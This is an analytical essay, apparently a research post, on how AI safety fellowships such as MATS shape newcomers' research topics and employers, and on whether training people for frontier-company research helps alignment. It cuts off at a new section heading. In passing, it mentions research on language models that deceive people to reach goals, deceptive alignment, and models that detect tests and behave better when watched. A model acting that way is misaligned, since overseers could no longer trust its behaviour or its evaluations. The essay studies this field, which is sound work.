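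Researchers in other fields have also had difficulty separating a supervisor's influence from the choice of supervisor. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied whether young biomedical scientists became more likely to patent their work if their advisers did. A scientist who already wanted to make money from research might have looked for an adviser with patents, just as a prepared fellow might look for a mentor at C.

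Liu and colleagues argue that people usually choose each other for a few reasons related to their work and are then exposed to each other's wider attitudes. They call this "partially deliberate" matching. For example, a student may choose an adviser for her knowledge of proteins and only later learn how she feels about patents.

To deal with the deliberate part, they used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to fellows whose mentor was unusual for someone like them. In the invented program, half of the prepared fellows had a mentor at C, so every prepared fellow gets a weight of 2. Only one in eight of the other fellows had a mentor at C. Those who did get a weight of 8, and the rest get about 1.14.

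After weighting, the fellows with mentors at C and the fellows with mentors elsewhere each represent 40 prepared people and 160 others. C hires 13% of each weighted group, so the placement ratio is now 1 instead of 2.5. This is correct because the mentors in that example had no effect. The method only works if the researcher measured preparation well. If some fellows secretly had a job at C in mind, the weighted ratio would still be too high.

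Liu and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects a person's career only by affecting which adviser they get. In a fellowship, this could be a mentor's illness that forces some fellows to switch to a mentor at another organization. Using both methods and qualitative evidence, they concluded that advisers passed on their attitude to patents.

This makes it plausible that alignment mentors influence fellows' attitudes to employers. Someone might choose Nanda to learn interpretability and then spend months with a person who thinks Google DeepMind is a good place to do it. It is weaker evidence that mentors influence topics, since fellows and mentors usually match on topic. It also applies less well to Anthropic's own program, where applicants choose the employer deliberately. Academic training also usually lasts years, while many fellows have a mentor for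 only a few months.

A randomized experiment avoids most of the selection problem. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class in which students were randomly assigned a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to join a young company, but no more likely to found one.

The effect was stronger for students whose parents weren't entrepreneurs. If alignment is similar, mentors would influence newcomers who know nobody else in the field much more than someone who has already worked at two safety organizations. Eesley and Wang also found no sign that mentors were pushing students into worse ventures, so a mentor's influence on someone's career isn't necessarily bad for them.

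A fellowship could run a similar experiment on a small scale. Mentors wouldn't want to take fellows at random, but when a company mentor and a nonprofit mentor would both be happy with either of two applicants, MATS could assign those two by lot. It could also study fellows who end up far from their first choice, such as the 42 in summer 2026 who got a low choice of stream or one they hadn't ranked. One cohort would be too small, though. If 20 of those 42 had mentors at a company, and it hired a quarter of them and a tenth of the other 22, the comparison would be between five people and two.

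## The share of theoretical and long-horizon work

If company mentors push newcomers toward experiments, theory's share of newcomers' research should fall as companies supply more of the mentors. MATS is the best place to check because it has released some information about topics for most of its cohorts. Theory's share of the program seems to have fallen considerably between 2022 and 2024, and has probably stayed at around a tenth or less since then, depending on what counts as theory.

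The program's name has also moved away from theory. MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" in 2022 and "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" by 2023. It now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

### Mentors in 2022 and 2023

For the 2022 cohorts, the mentors are a better guide to the amount of theoretical work than topic shares are. In summer 2022, MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, who came from OpenAI, ARC, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and other organizations. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, which announced the next cohort, named 17 mentors. At least five of them were known mainly for theoretical work: Stuart Armstrong, Andrew Critch, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares and John Wentworth.

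Of those five, only Wentworth was among the 15 mentors in summer 2023. Kosoy came back for winter 2023–24, when the 23 mentors also included David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees of safety. By this narrow count, the theorists' share of mentors fell from 29% to 7% and then rose to 9%. The fall would be smaller if we also counted people who study cooperation between AI systems or who reason about what language models are, since several of them mentored in 2023.

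MATS was becoming more experimental largely through mentors who didn't work at frontier companies. Of the five new mentors in summer 2023, only Ethan Perez worked at one. Most of the 16 who joined that winter came from universities and nonprofits.

### Topic shares from 2023 to 2026

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
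| Summer 2023 | Final projects | 20% | 33% | Not given | Not given |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | Not given |
| Summer 2024 | Plan for fellows' research | 35% | 17% | 27% | Not given |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | 22% | 31% | 13% |
| Cohort in January 2026 | Unclear | 26% | 27% | 18% | 12% |

The first row comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023), by Rocket (a username), Gil and colleagues. The row covers only mechanistic interpretability, and a project could belong to more than one category. Kidd gave the approximate figures in the last row in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, along with 10% for governance and 9% for security. His numbers add up to 102%. He was answering a question about mentors, so he may not have meant fellows.

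MATS reported that interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research in the winter 2023–24 cohort and featured in 52% of presentations. One mentor counted about 8 of the cohort's 23 mentors (35%) as working on mechanistic interpretability. The share of mentors is the lowest of the three figures partly because one of them, Nanda, had so many fellows.

We can therefore infer very little from a change of a few points between cohorts. The fall in interpretability's share from 44% to about a quarter is probably real, since MATS had planned to reduce it. The mix of oversight, control and evaluations also changed a lot, but these are mostly experimental subjects, and the companies like all of them.

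MATS didn't report theory's share for winter 2023–24 or summer 2024, but the shares of other subjects put an upper limit on it. The three subjects listed for winter 2023–24 add up to 79%, which leaves 21% for everything else, including governance. The plan for summer 2024 also left 21%. Unless some theorists were counted under interpretability, theory was well below a fifth of the program by then.

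### Why "agency" isn't the same as theory

The agency figures overstate how many fellows worked on agent foundations. Kidd described agency as a catch-all for cooperative AI and agent foundations, and he seemed to include research on whether AI systems are sentient. A fellow who ran experiments on how language models bargain with each other could be in this category without doing any theory. If half of the ten agency fellows in winter 2024–25 did theory, those five made up about 6% of the cohort, compared with 13% for the whole category.

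The old categories could also place theoretical work under another heading. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, mentored fellows in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. MATS would probably have counted his fellows under interpretability.

MATS has since replaced these categories. Kidd said the new tracks describe how people work and what kind of person does the work, while the old ones described how the research was supposed to reduce risk. This should make theory easier to count from now on, but it means we can't compare the new theory track with the old agency track.

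The new track is broad too. In May 2026, MATS listed streams on agent foundations, singular learning theory, AI welfare, methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, and improving people's collective intelligence. For that last part of the work, the mentor usually wanted someone with experience building software.

For autumn 2026, MATS listed eight theory streams. Two of them are close to agent foundations. One asks when a reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another, and the other tries to understand intelligence as something that involves many agents, which may merge with or threaten each other. The remaining six are:

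- ARC's mathematical explanations of neural networks
- simplified models of how training goes wrong
- ways for AI systems to prove that their outputs are correct
- the structure of the representations inside language models
- AI welfare
- how to make AI better at conceptual reasoning

Most of this research is theoretical, but several streams also include experiments. In the stream on proofs of correctness, researchers test their intuitions on both tiny and frontier models, and often pair a theorem with an experiment in the same paper.

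### The theory track in 2026 and 2027

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 62 different streams across seven tracks for winter 2027. The empirical track has 37 of them and the theory track has six, or about 10%, which is close to the 12% or 13% for agency in earlier years. Four of the six theory streams are also in the empirical track. Only two streams (3% of the total), ARC's and Richard Ngo's, are in theory alone.

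Counting streams probably overstates the share of theoretical work, because Anthropic counts as one stream even though many of its researchers mentor in it. The list doesn't include the autumn stream on trust between reasoners. Its mentor may return, as Kosoy did, so one absence doesn't show that the subject is disappearing.

MATS also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations for autumn 2026. These tracks reduce theory's share of the program even if the number of places for theorists doesn't fall.

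Applicants are more interested in theory than one would expect from the list of streams. For summer 2026, 687 of the 2,203 applicants, or 31%, told MATS they were interested in the theory track. They received 36 of the 126 offers. But applicants could choose several tracks, so these 36 people didn't necessarily join theory streams.

MATS made 126 offers, including 107 to people who had chosen the empirical track and 36 to people who had chosen theory. Those two figures add up to 17 more than the total, so at least 17 people must have chosen both. At most 19 people, or 15% of those with offers, had chosen theory but not the empirical track, and some of them may have joined a governance stream instead.

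### A smaller share can mean more theorists

MATS has grown so quickly that the share of fellows working on theory can fall while their number rises. In winter 2024–25, 10 of 77 fellows (13%) worked on agency. If 10% of a cohort of 120 did, that would be 12 fellows, two more than before.

The yearly totals differ more. Two cohorts like the one in winter 2024–25 would have 20 agency fellows. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and if each had 120 fellows, a 10% share would be 36 agency fellows a year. Even a 5.6% share would give about 20.

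The same is true if we start from summer 2022. If half of the 31 fellows in that cohort did theory, that was about 16 people. A cohort of 120 would have as many if 13% did theory. So theory could have lost most of its share at MATS since 2022 without any drop in the number of fellows doing it.

The share of theorists in the field also depends on the people already in it. Suppose a field has 500 researchers, 50 of them theorists, and a cohort of 120 joins, including seven theorists. The field now has 57 theorists among 620 researchers, and their share has dropped from 10% to 9.2%. If five of the original theorists then switch to other topics, 52 are left and the share falls to 8.4%. Losing those five nearly cancels out the gain of seven, and experienced theorists are probably harder to replace than newcomers would be.

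Newcomers who do experiments haven't always been drawn away from theory, either. One fellow in summer 2023 said that without MATS they would have been writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics, probably unrelated to alignment. That person wasn't working on alignment theory before MATS, whatever they studied there.

Theory's share of MATS might also differ from its share of the field because theorists can go elsewhere. Kidd explained that MATS has never felt the need to give governance more places than its selection committee recommended, because other fellowships specialize in governance. Governance has been roughly a tenth of MATS for two years, but that doesn't mean a tenth of newcomers to AI safety work on it. Similarly, if more theorists now choose a fellowship such as Iliad or PIBBSS, theory could shrink at MATS while it grows in the field. Checking this would require adding up the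 theory places in all the fellowships for several years, and counting established researchers by agenda using the same categories each time.

### Possible causes of the decline

Companies' preferences are one explanation for theory's smaller share, and there are at least five others. They predict somewhat different things.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Company mentors | Theory falls as companies supply more mentors, and falls most among those mentors' fellows |
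| Funders' preferences | Theory falls among nonprofit mentors too, and recovers if new funders arrive |
| Better models to study | Experiments grow everywhere, but theorists don't become fewer |
| Shorter timelines | Slow experiments decline along with theory |
| MIRI's change of direction | Several theorists leave at about the same time |
| Too few theory mentors | Programs turn away good applicants who are interested in theory |

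The evidence that company mentors reduced the share of theoretical and long-horizon work is fairly weak. Theorists became scarce among MATS's mentors in 2023, when most of the new mentors came from outside the companies. From winter 2024–25 to early 2026, the companies' safety teams were growing quickly, but agency's share hardly changed. Still, about a third of the fellows in winter 2023–24 had company mentors, who may well have contributed to the cohort's emphasis on experiments. We can't tell whether they did unless MATS reports topics separately for fellows with and without company mentors.

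Studies of AI research in general provide only indirect evidence. Strauss and colleagues' comparison of papers, described in "Which alignment research AI companies do and why", found that companies and universities favor different subjects. Because it compared institutions, it can't show whether researchers change topics when they join a company or whether companies hire people who already prefer those topics. A better study would follow the same researchers for several years before and after they changed employers. Even those results might not apply to alignment. A university researcher who studies misinformation may have little contact with AI companies, while alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits often know each other, share mentors and read the same forums. Companies could therefore influence nonprofit research too, in which case comparing the two would understate the companies'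 effect on topic choice.

MATS has said that its choice of mentors depended partly on its funders' preferences. It was replying to a reader who commented when Rocket and colleagues reported the topics of the summer 2023 projects. The reader worried that MATS was concentrating on research with quick, clear results at the expense of more speculative and neglected work, and would have preferred about half as much work on evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, or even less. MATS said it was looking for other funders so that it could support more speculative research.

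In the same reply, though, MATS said it largely agreed with its funders. It saw itself mainly as a program for "prosaic" alignment, and thought projects that often "touch reality" tend to be the most valuable. It supported more speculative agendas partly as a hedge and partly because one of them might change how the field thinks, and the cohort included projects in agent foundations. So we can't say how much theory MATS would have supported with different funders, and it might have chosen much the same mentors.

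After the following cohort, MATS wrote that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition" of the field. This is similar to the claim about company mentors, except that here the program would be steering the field.

Because there are better models to study, researchers can now run experiments on questions that they could once study only in theory. For example, Evan Hubinger and others described how training could lead to deceptive alignment before any model was capable of it. Researchers have since created situations in which language models deceive people to achieve a goal, and Hubinger now mentors fellows at Anthropic, where he can study such behavior directly.

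This cause fits the growth of experiments at universities and nonprofits better than company influence does. It also means theory's smaller share could partly be a sign of success, because some theoretical questions became concrete enough to test. But if this cause were the full explanation, the number of theorists should have held up, and the mentor lists suggest it fell for a while in 2023. Some theorists may have switched to experiments because they found them more promising.

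AI tools could widen the gap. The mentors of the autumn 2026 stream on conceptual reasoning point out that AI companies have a strong incentive to make models better at skills such as coding. Conceptual questions often have no clear right answer to train on, so models may improve more slowly at them. If so, AI will speed up experiments more than work on definitions. This argument applies less to proofs, because a computer can check them.

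Researchers who expect powerful AI soon have less reason to start projects that take many years. In January 2026, Kidd considered 2033 a reasonable middle estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at about 20%. A theorist who needs fifteen years would finish after both dates. Kidd thought people should worry most about the earlier dates, because they leave less time to prepare.

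Kidd also said that most of the field's money and staff support a strategy that Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). The aim is to build an AI system that is safe and capable enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development. Someone who accepts this strategy will probably work on controlling and testing the first such system, and leave the deeper questions until it can help with them. People can accept the strategy whoever employs them, so it would reduce the share of theory at nonprofits as well as companies.

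MIRI had been one of the main employers of theoretical alignment researchers, but by spring 2024 it had moved toward governance. Kidd said he would have been excited to see five researchers continue their work at MIRI on what he called empirical agent foundations. One of the five, Peter Barnett, was already exploring technical governance there with Lisa Thiergart. Both had been MATS fellows, and Thiergart is now a MATS mentor in systems security.

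Five people is a lot for such a small field. MATS had only six agency mentors in winter 2024–25, and not all of them did theory. But theorists had already become scarce among MATS's mentors the year before, so MIRI's change of direction can't explain the whole decline. MIRI was also pessimistic about getting results in time, so its change was partly an effect of shorter timelines and doesn't support the idea that companies drew people away.

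The summer 2026 applications support the explanation that there are too few theory mentors. Streams rank the applicants they would take if they had room. They ranked 75 people who had expressed interest in theory, but only 36 of them got offers. The other 39 made up 62% of the 63-person waiting list, while people interested in theory made up 31% of all applicants. Among ranked applicants, 73% of those who had chosen the empirical track got an offer, compared with 48% of those who had chosen theory.

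This suggests that MATS could have filled more theory places with people its mentors considered good enough. It isn't conclusive, because many of the 39 had also chosen other tracks, and theory streams may have longer reserve lists. But if the main problem were that too few newcomers were interested, we wouldn't expect so many of them on the waiting list.

A shortage of mentors could have begun with any of the other causes and can then sustain itself. Suppose there are 30 experimental mentors and 10 theorists. In each round, experimental mentors take 2.6 fellows each and theorists take 1.7, the averages for interpretability and agency respectively in winter 2024–25. One fellow in ten becomes a mentor in the same subject by the next round, and nobody leaves. After five rounds there are about 95 experimental mentors and 22 theorists. The number of theorists has more than doubled, but their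 share has dropped from 25% to 19% without anyone changing a fellow's mind, and regardless of who employs the mentors.

### How admissions divide mathematicians and programmers

Some people who could do theory go into experimental interpretability instead. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, looked at which applicants different kinds of streams ranked. It covered 34 streams that accepted empirical-track applicants, including 13 on control and oversight, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 8 on interpretability. It left out Nanda's stream, which has its own admissions process.

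Interpretability streams valued mathematics far more than other streams did. Among otherwise similar applicants, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher was associated with about three times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. That estimate is rough because these streams ranked only 41 people. Still, mathematicians who want to work on alignment can choose from eight interpretability streams, and many of the mentors will be glad to have them. Interpretability therefore competes with theory for the same people, and it has more places than theory does.

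Programming tests may have put theorists at a disadvantage in earlier cohorts. MATS (2026) found that in three cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal test predicted who got a place but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. This could be partly because most applicants with low scores were not admitted, so their performance could not be observed. MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. If MATS rejected some mathematicians because they were slow programmers, it may have gained little by doing so. However, these tests mostly affected applicants to experimental streams, so they can't explain why there were so few theory streams.

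### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Slow research besides theory could also be declining. By January 2026, some interpretability researchers had moved from ambitious attempts to understand neural networks to more pragmatic work. Google DeepMind's researchers are the most relevant example because they also supervise many MATS fellows.

Nanda looks for problems that will matter when AGI arrives and that researchers can study on today's models. One example from his summer 2026 MATS stream is finding out why a model did something that looked alarming. Another is preventing a model from detecting that it is being tested, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual.

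The first condition concerns long-term value, but the second excludes most research that can't show progress soon. For example, a complete account of how a network works might be extremely valuable when AGI arrives, but it fails the second condition if nobody can say what progress toward it would look like this year.

Nanda's colleague Arthur Conmy applies a similar standard to methods. Fellows in his stream test interpretability techniques on safety problems, sometimes comparing them with simpler alternatives. This is a good way to avoid overrating an elegant technique that doesn't help, but it puts techniques that would need many years to outperform the alternatives at a disadvantage.

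The topic shares don't show this shift, even though it happened at around the time they cover. Interpretability was 23% of MATS in winter 2024–25 and about 26% a year later. To measure the shift, we would need to know how long each project's authors expected to wait for a useful result, which MATS could easily ask them.

Ambitious interpretability continues, mostly in smaller organizations. In 2026, Lee Sharkey of the start-up Goodfire offered a stream on reverse-engineering neural networks. He let fellows help choose the direction because he thinks good research depends on their own motivation. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai of the research group Simplex study how a language model represents its uncertainty about the text it is predicting, and hope to find "the building blocks of cognition". Kidd called work like theirs, and Timaeus's work applying singular learning theory, a little closer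 to a moonshot but very promising. Among the frontier companies, Anthropic still has a large interpretability program, so Google DeepMind's change of direction isn't industry-wide.

Pragmatic interpretability is the best evidence that shorter timelines have affected what researchers work on. Nanda judges problems by what will matter when AGI arrives, so his research has to be useful by then. Company influence could also explain the turn toward useful results, and Google DeepMind's safety team has moved closer to the company's products. But a model that can't tell when it is being tested is useful to people worried about future models and has no obvious use for customers.

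Beliefs about timelines can't be the whole explanation either. Researchers at Simplex and Timaeus hear the same forecasts as researchers at Google DeepMind, but they have kept working on long-horizon problems. They may doubt the forecasts, or expect AI systems to finish what they start. Their organizations were also founded to pursue a particular line of research, which would be hard to drop. A team inside a large company can change direction and keep its funding, so it may respond more quickly to new evidence and to what its employer wants.

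## Whether training people for company research helps or harms alignment

In 2024, MATS published a review of its winter 2023–24 program, and readers argued over whether MATS had become a supplier of staff to AI companies. Akash Wasil started the argument after noticing that fellows' three favorite organizations were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government institute, at METR or by starting something new.

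This disagreement depends on whether companies do the research that alignment most needs, so better hiring data wouldn't settle it. If they do, mentors who steer fellows toward that research are helping. If they don't, it's a problem that so many newcomers want to work at companies, whether or not a mentor gave them the idea.

### Access to models and experienced colleagues

Neel Nanda defended the fellows' preferences, but noted that he was "obviously pretty biased" as a Google DeepMind employee. He thought it was extremely important that whoever builds AGI has a world-class alignment team. Some research also requires direct access to a frontier model. He believed this was generally true of oversight, which also needs a lot of computing power, but he was less sure about control, where he thought Redwood was doing good work. He also expected beginners to learn more at a company, especially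 about engineering, because more of their colleagues would be very good. He was defending only work on alignment and similar teams, and thought it would be bad if fellows wanted to join teams that make models more powerful.

People who advise against working at frontier companies reply that a company is a poor place to learn. The companies are so selective that anyone they hire for machine learning research can probably already do excellent research elsewhere. New staff may also find high turnover and little mentoring. Kidd's account of managers with 10 to 20 people reporting to them fits the concern about mentoring, although a newcomer can learn a lot from colleagues even if their manager is busy.

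Fellows in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs mostly work without internal systems, so they benefit from the access Nanda described only if the company hires them. Even then, a researcher who discovers something important about a private model may have signed an agreement not to share it, and Nanda thought company teams were most useful when they could publish.

Kidd saw a growing belief among people in AI safety that most useful alignment research will happen at the companies, or at outside auditors with special access to the companies' models, particularly once AI systems can help with the research. Wasil thought only part of the field believed this, and that the field as a whole was moving more strongly toward policy.

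Someone could test the claim about access by checking which results in a year of the companies' safety papers an outsider with public models could have obtained. If an outsider could have obtained most of them, access is a weak reason to send people to companies. Someone could test the claim about learning by comparing similar fellows two years after some took jobs at companies and others at nonprofits.

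### Whether companies need help with recruiting

Wasil accepted that the companies' alignment teams care about making progress, and that joining one is sometimes the best thing a fellow can do. But he objected that companies can already attract and pay top technical people much more easily than governments can. A fellow who joins Anthropic may therefore add less than one who joins a government institute. He acknowledged that working in AI policy might bias him.

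He also didn't accept MATS's appeal to fellows' interests as a defense of the program, because MATS had helped create those interests by choosing the mentors and the fellows. He would have liked MATS to add many more governance mentors and move toward the balance at ERA, the fellowship that planned to have most of its fellows work on governance.

Kidd replied that MATS wanted more governance mentors but couldn't find them, and that its invitations had drawn a poor response. Other fellowships, including those at RAND and GovAI, were already using most of the available people. He also thought some governance researchers might not want to be associated with alignment or the Berkeley community around it, and MATS was considering ways to support them separately. He said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of its governance mentors.

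This is a good answer to the complaint about governance, but it doesn't show that companies need MATS's help. MATS could be short of governance mentors and still send too many of its technical fellows to companies.

Kidd also replied that fellows might have few good alternatives. He asked how many people the government institutes, METR and the evaluation group Apollo Research were hiring, and whether governance jobs would go to experienced policy researchers instead of former fellows. Many alumni who had tried to start organizations told him they had trouble raising money. One reader thought about $300,000 would support three people for nine months and be fairly easy to raise, but another questioned how easy it would be.

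MATS also believed that a stronger pool of applicants would lead companies to hire more safety researchers in total. That depends on whether good applicants or approved positions are scarcer. If a team will hire ten people regardless, an excellent fellow contributes only the difference between their work and that of the eleventh-best applicant. The fellow contributes much more if the team would otherwise have left the position empty because it couldn't find anyone good enough. Companies could check their records to see whether they filled the position each time a former fellow turned down an offer.

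### Wei Dai's argument about recognized problems

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some good safety research may make things worse. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the system even if nobody has solved it. Dai uses two categories for simplicity but says the difference is one of degree.

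If leaders delay deployment until the problems they recognize appear solved, anyone who helps solve those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't recognize. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making leaders aware of an illegible problem (one they don't yet recognize) doesn't have this disadvantage, and he considers it "almost as good as solving it".

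Suppose a company's leaders recognize one problem that will take six years to solve, but not another that will take eight. The table shows what happens if they wait for a solution to every problem they recognize, and what happens if competition makes them deploy in year 5 regardless.

| Leaders' policy | What researchers do | Deployment | Recognized problem | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
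| Wait | Continue as before | Year 6 | Solved | 2 years from a solution |
| Wait | Solve the recognized problem in 4 years | Year 4 | Solved | 4 years from a solution |
| Wait | Persuade leaders that the other problem matters | Year 8 | Solved | Solved |
| Deploy in year 5 | Continue as before | Year 5 | 1 year from a solution | 3 years from a solution |
| Deploy in year 5 | Solve the recognized problem in 4 years | Year 5 | Solved | 3 years from a solution |

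Faster work on the recognized problem does harm if the leaders would wait for a solution, and good if they would go ahead without one. The argument that it does harm is therefore strongest for the most careful companies, which are the most likely to wait.

Dai calls a problem "legible" if leaders see that it matters, while research is "lab-legible" if a company's staff can quickly judge its quality and use. A long proof that a model will never help anyone build a weapon would address a problem every leader recognizes, but few staff could check it. An experiment that reveals an unexpected fault in a current model is easy to judge and could make leaders aware of a problem they had missed. A mentor who encourages fellows to do lab-legible work may therefore be encouraging the kind of work Dai wants.

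Dai doesn't expect this to happen often at companies. In a discussion under his follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he wrote that alignment work there "will almost by definition be work on legible problems". He made exceptions for people who can explain why theirs is not on legible problems, and for people who try to make their colleagues aware of neglected problems. Dai had worked out the original argument while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. A reader suggested that someone like Carlsmith could explain illegible problems to Anthropic's employees. Dai agreed and hoped Carlsmith would.

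### Replies to Dai

Several readers of Dai's first post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok. Another reader thought that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem. These comments are from 2025, and leaders may become more cautious as models become more dangerous.

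Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems delay deployment. This version is easier to defend, but it covers much less research. When a reader asked for examples of highly legible problems, Dai mentioned AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons or openly express a wish to cause human extinction. Much of the companies' interpretability research probably doesn't delay any release, so the narrower argument gives people no reason to avoid that work.

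Carlsmith works on Anthropic's "model spec", a document that describes how its models should behave. One reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the spec was weak, so without Carlsmith's work dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec. The same reader argued that the best time to work on a problem is often when it has become visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai's comparison depends on legible and illegible problems being equally easy to make progress on, and usually they aren't.

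Another reply, which Dai anticipated and attributed to Paul Christiano, is that researchers may need to solve an easier, recognized problem before they can solve a harder one that few people recognize. For example, learning to align current models with RLHF might teach them what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai questioned how promising the later methods for aligning those more capable models are, and asked whether it would be better to aim for even less legible problems.

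John Wentworth, one of MATS's early theoretical mentors, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but for a different reason. He thinks the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible problems worse, and RLHF is his main example. He doesn't worry much that this progress will make leaders overconfident. If he is right, the research does harm even when no leader changes a deployment date.

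Illegible problems might also be less important. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of such problems, includes people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good, and the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy. A reader argued that if people have tried for years and failed to describe how a problem leads to catastrophe, it probably doesn't. He wanted an example of a problem that once seemed obscure and later became obviously important.

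Deceptive alignment may be an example of an obscure problem that later became visible. Theorists described it before any model was capable of it, and it became easier for leaders to recognize partly because researchers, including some at companies, demonstrated it in real models. This supports Dai's view that people should make obscure problems visible, but it weakens the case against doing so with experiments that AI companies can easily understand.

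Someone could get better evidence on whether leaders wait by listing every release that a company delayed over a safety problem. Dai's argument would be much stronger if the company released the model soon after fixing that problem, without looking for others. If it instead used the delay to search for problems it hadn't considered, solving the first one might not have lost any time.

### What experiments correct and what they miss

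One interpretability researcher who has become more pessimistic about alignment theory compares it with theory in the rest of machine learning. In this researcher's view, most of that theory also fails, but theorists there can at least test their ideas on real neural networks. Alignment theorists have no AGI to test their ideas on, so they could keep a mistaken assumption for years without finding out.

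Interviewing Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz gave the example that many people in the community MATS came from had assumed developers wouldn't be able to teach an AI system human values. Kidd agreed that language models have turned out to understand human values in an important sense. But a model can understand values without acting on them, and Kidd thought worse problems could still come if AI systems develop coherent long-term goals. Labenz was also impressed by how well theorists had anticipated deceptive behavior when they had no AI systems to study.

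Experiments are most useful when people can survive their mistakes. One researcher who thinks alignment is going well compares AI systems to bridges, because engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. He concludes that Anthropic should continue its work and most other people should do something else. A theorist could accept the comparison for today's chatbots but reject it for an AI system that could stop anyone from building another. A reader of Dai's post noted that some of the most serious problems may not appear in today's models.

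Critics of experimental work also complain that researchers study what they can easily measure. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research*, a 2026 post by an interpretability researcher, describes a conversation with Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who now does policy research at Harvard, and reports that he considers mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety. It caricatures the typical paper as finding a correlation between two things, or a "cheating direction" in a model. The post is a secondhand account of one person's opinion, and it treats a varied field as if every paper were alike.

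A MATS mentor had a similar impression of a poster session, where most projects seemed fairly shallow. The mentor acknowledged that it's hard to do deep scientific work in three months, but also blamed incentives, saying that even if a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show people. This mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking, with only some blog posts to show for it, and now looks for fellows who would be happy to do the same. One applicant with no coding experience said it had been incredibly difficult to find mentors who offered this.

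Theoretical research can get feedback too. One advocate of formal methods thinks a good alignment theory should work on neural networks as soon as someone proposes it, or at least help produce something that does. He considers Wentworth's research, singular learning theory and the work on causal incentives at least partly successful by that standard. But a mentor who applied it strictly would reject ideas that take several years to become testable.

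Both sides could check how well their past work has held up. Researchers could repeat well-known alignment experiments from 2023 on the latest models and count how many results still hold. If few do, the original experiments may have measured quirks of particular models. Anthropic had a result like this in April 2026, when its agents' best training method made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The first experiment was misleading, but a second quickly revealed the problem. Someone could also list the predictions that theorists made before 2022 and check how many have come true.

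### Leaving slow research to AI systems

Kidd argues for starting slow research now because AI systems could later build on it and finish it quickly. But the same prediction could justify doing less of it, because human work may add little to what fast AI systems can do.

Suppose a theoretical project needs 15 years of human work, and in seven years AI systems become able to do research 50 times as fast as people. If nobody starts before then, the AI systems finish the project in about 3.6 months. If a theorist starts now and completes seven years of the work, the AI systems finish the rest in about 1.9 months, so the theorist's work saves about seven weeks.

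Now suppose that people must do three of the 15 years of work themselves, perhaps because they have to choose the definitions and decide whether the results mean what they seem to. If nobody prepares, the project takes those three years plus 12/50 of a year, or about 3.2 years. If the theorist does the three years of work first and then four years of the rest, the AI systems again need only two months. The preparation then saves about three years, which could matter a great deal if companies are deploying more powerful systems in the meantime.

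The value of preparing depends mostly on how much of the research AI systems can't speed up. Anthropic's experiments with AI agents suggest that the agents can do a lot once people have defined a problem and built tests for it. There is much less evidence about problems without tests, including many on Dai's list.

People may also have trouble judging research by AI systems. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out, as some comfort, that companies will work hard to solve this problem because it will also arise in other fields they want to automate. But mistakes in those fields may be less harmful, and solutions may come too late for alignment. In the discussion of his list of problems, Dai worried that it's much easier to make an AI system seem competent at philosophy than to make it competent. He would prefer to pause AI development, and to make AI systems better at philosophy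 as part of a backup plan.

A reader of Dai's first post thought most of his philosophical problems could wait until after AGI, as long as people could still correct the system. But someone would have to decide when and how to correct it. The reader acknowledged that public pressure could lead people to replace the right answers with wrong ones.

Kidd acknowledged that a strong camp believes no AI system can be useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. He thought Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had already proved them wrong about software engineering. He added that people who think alignment requires serious research taste would say AI was still nowhere near good enough. They would have more reason than Kidd to train theorists now.

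### The case against joining a frontier company

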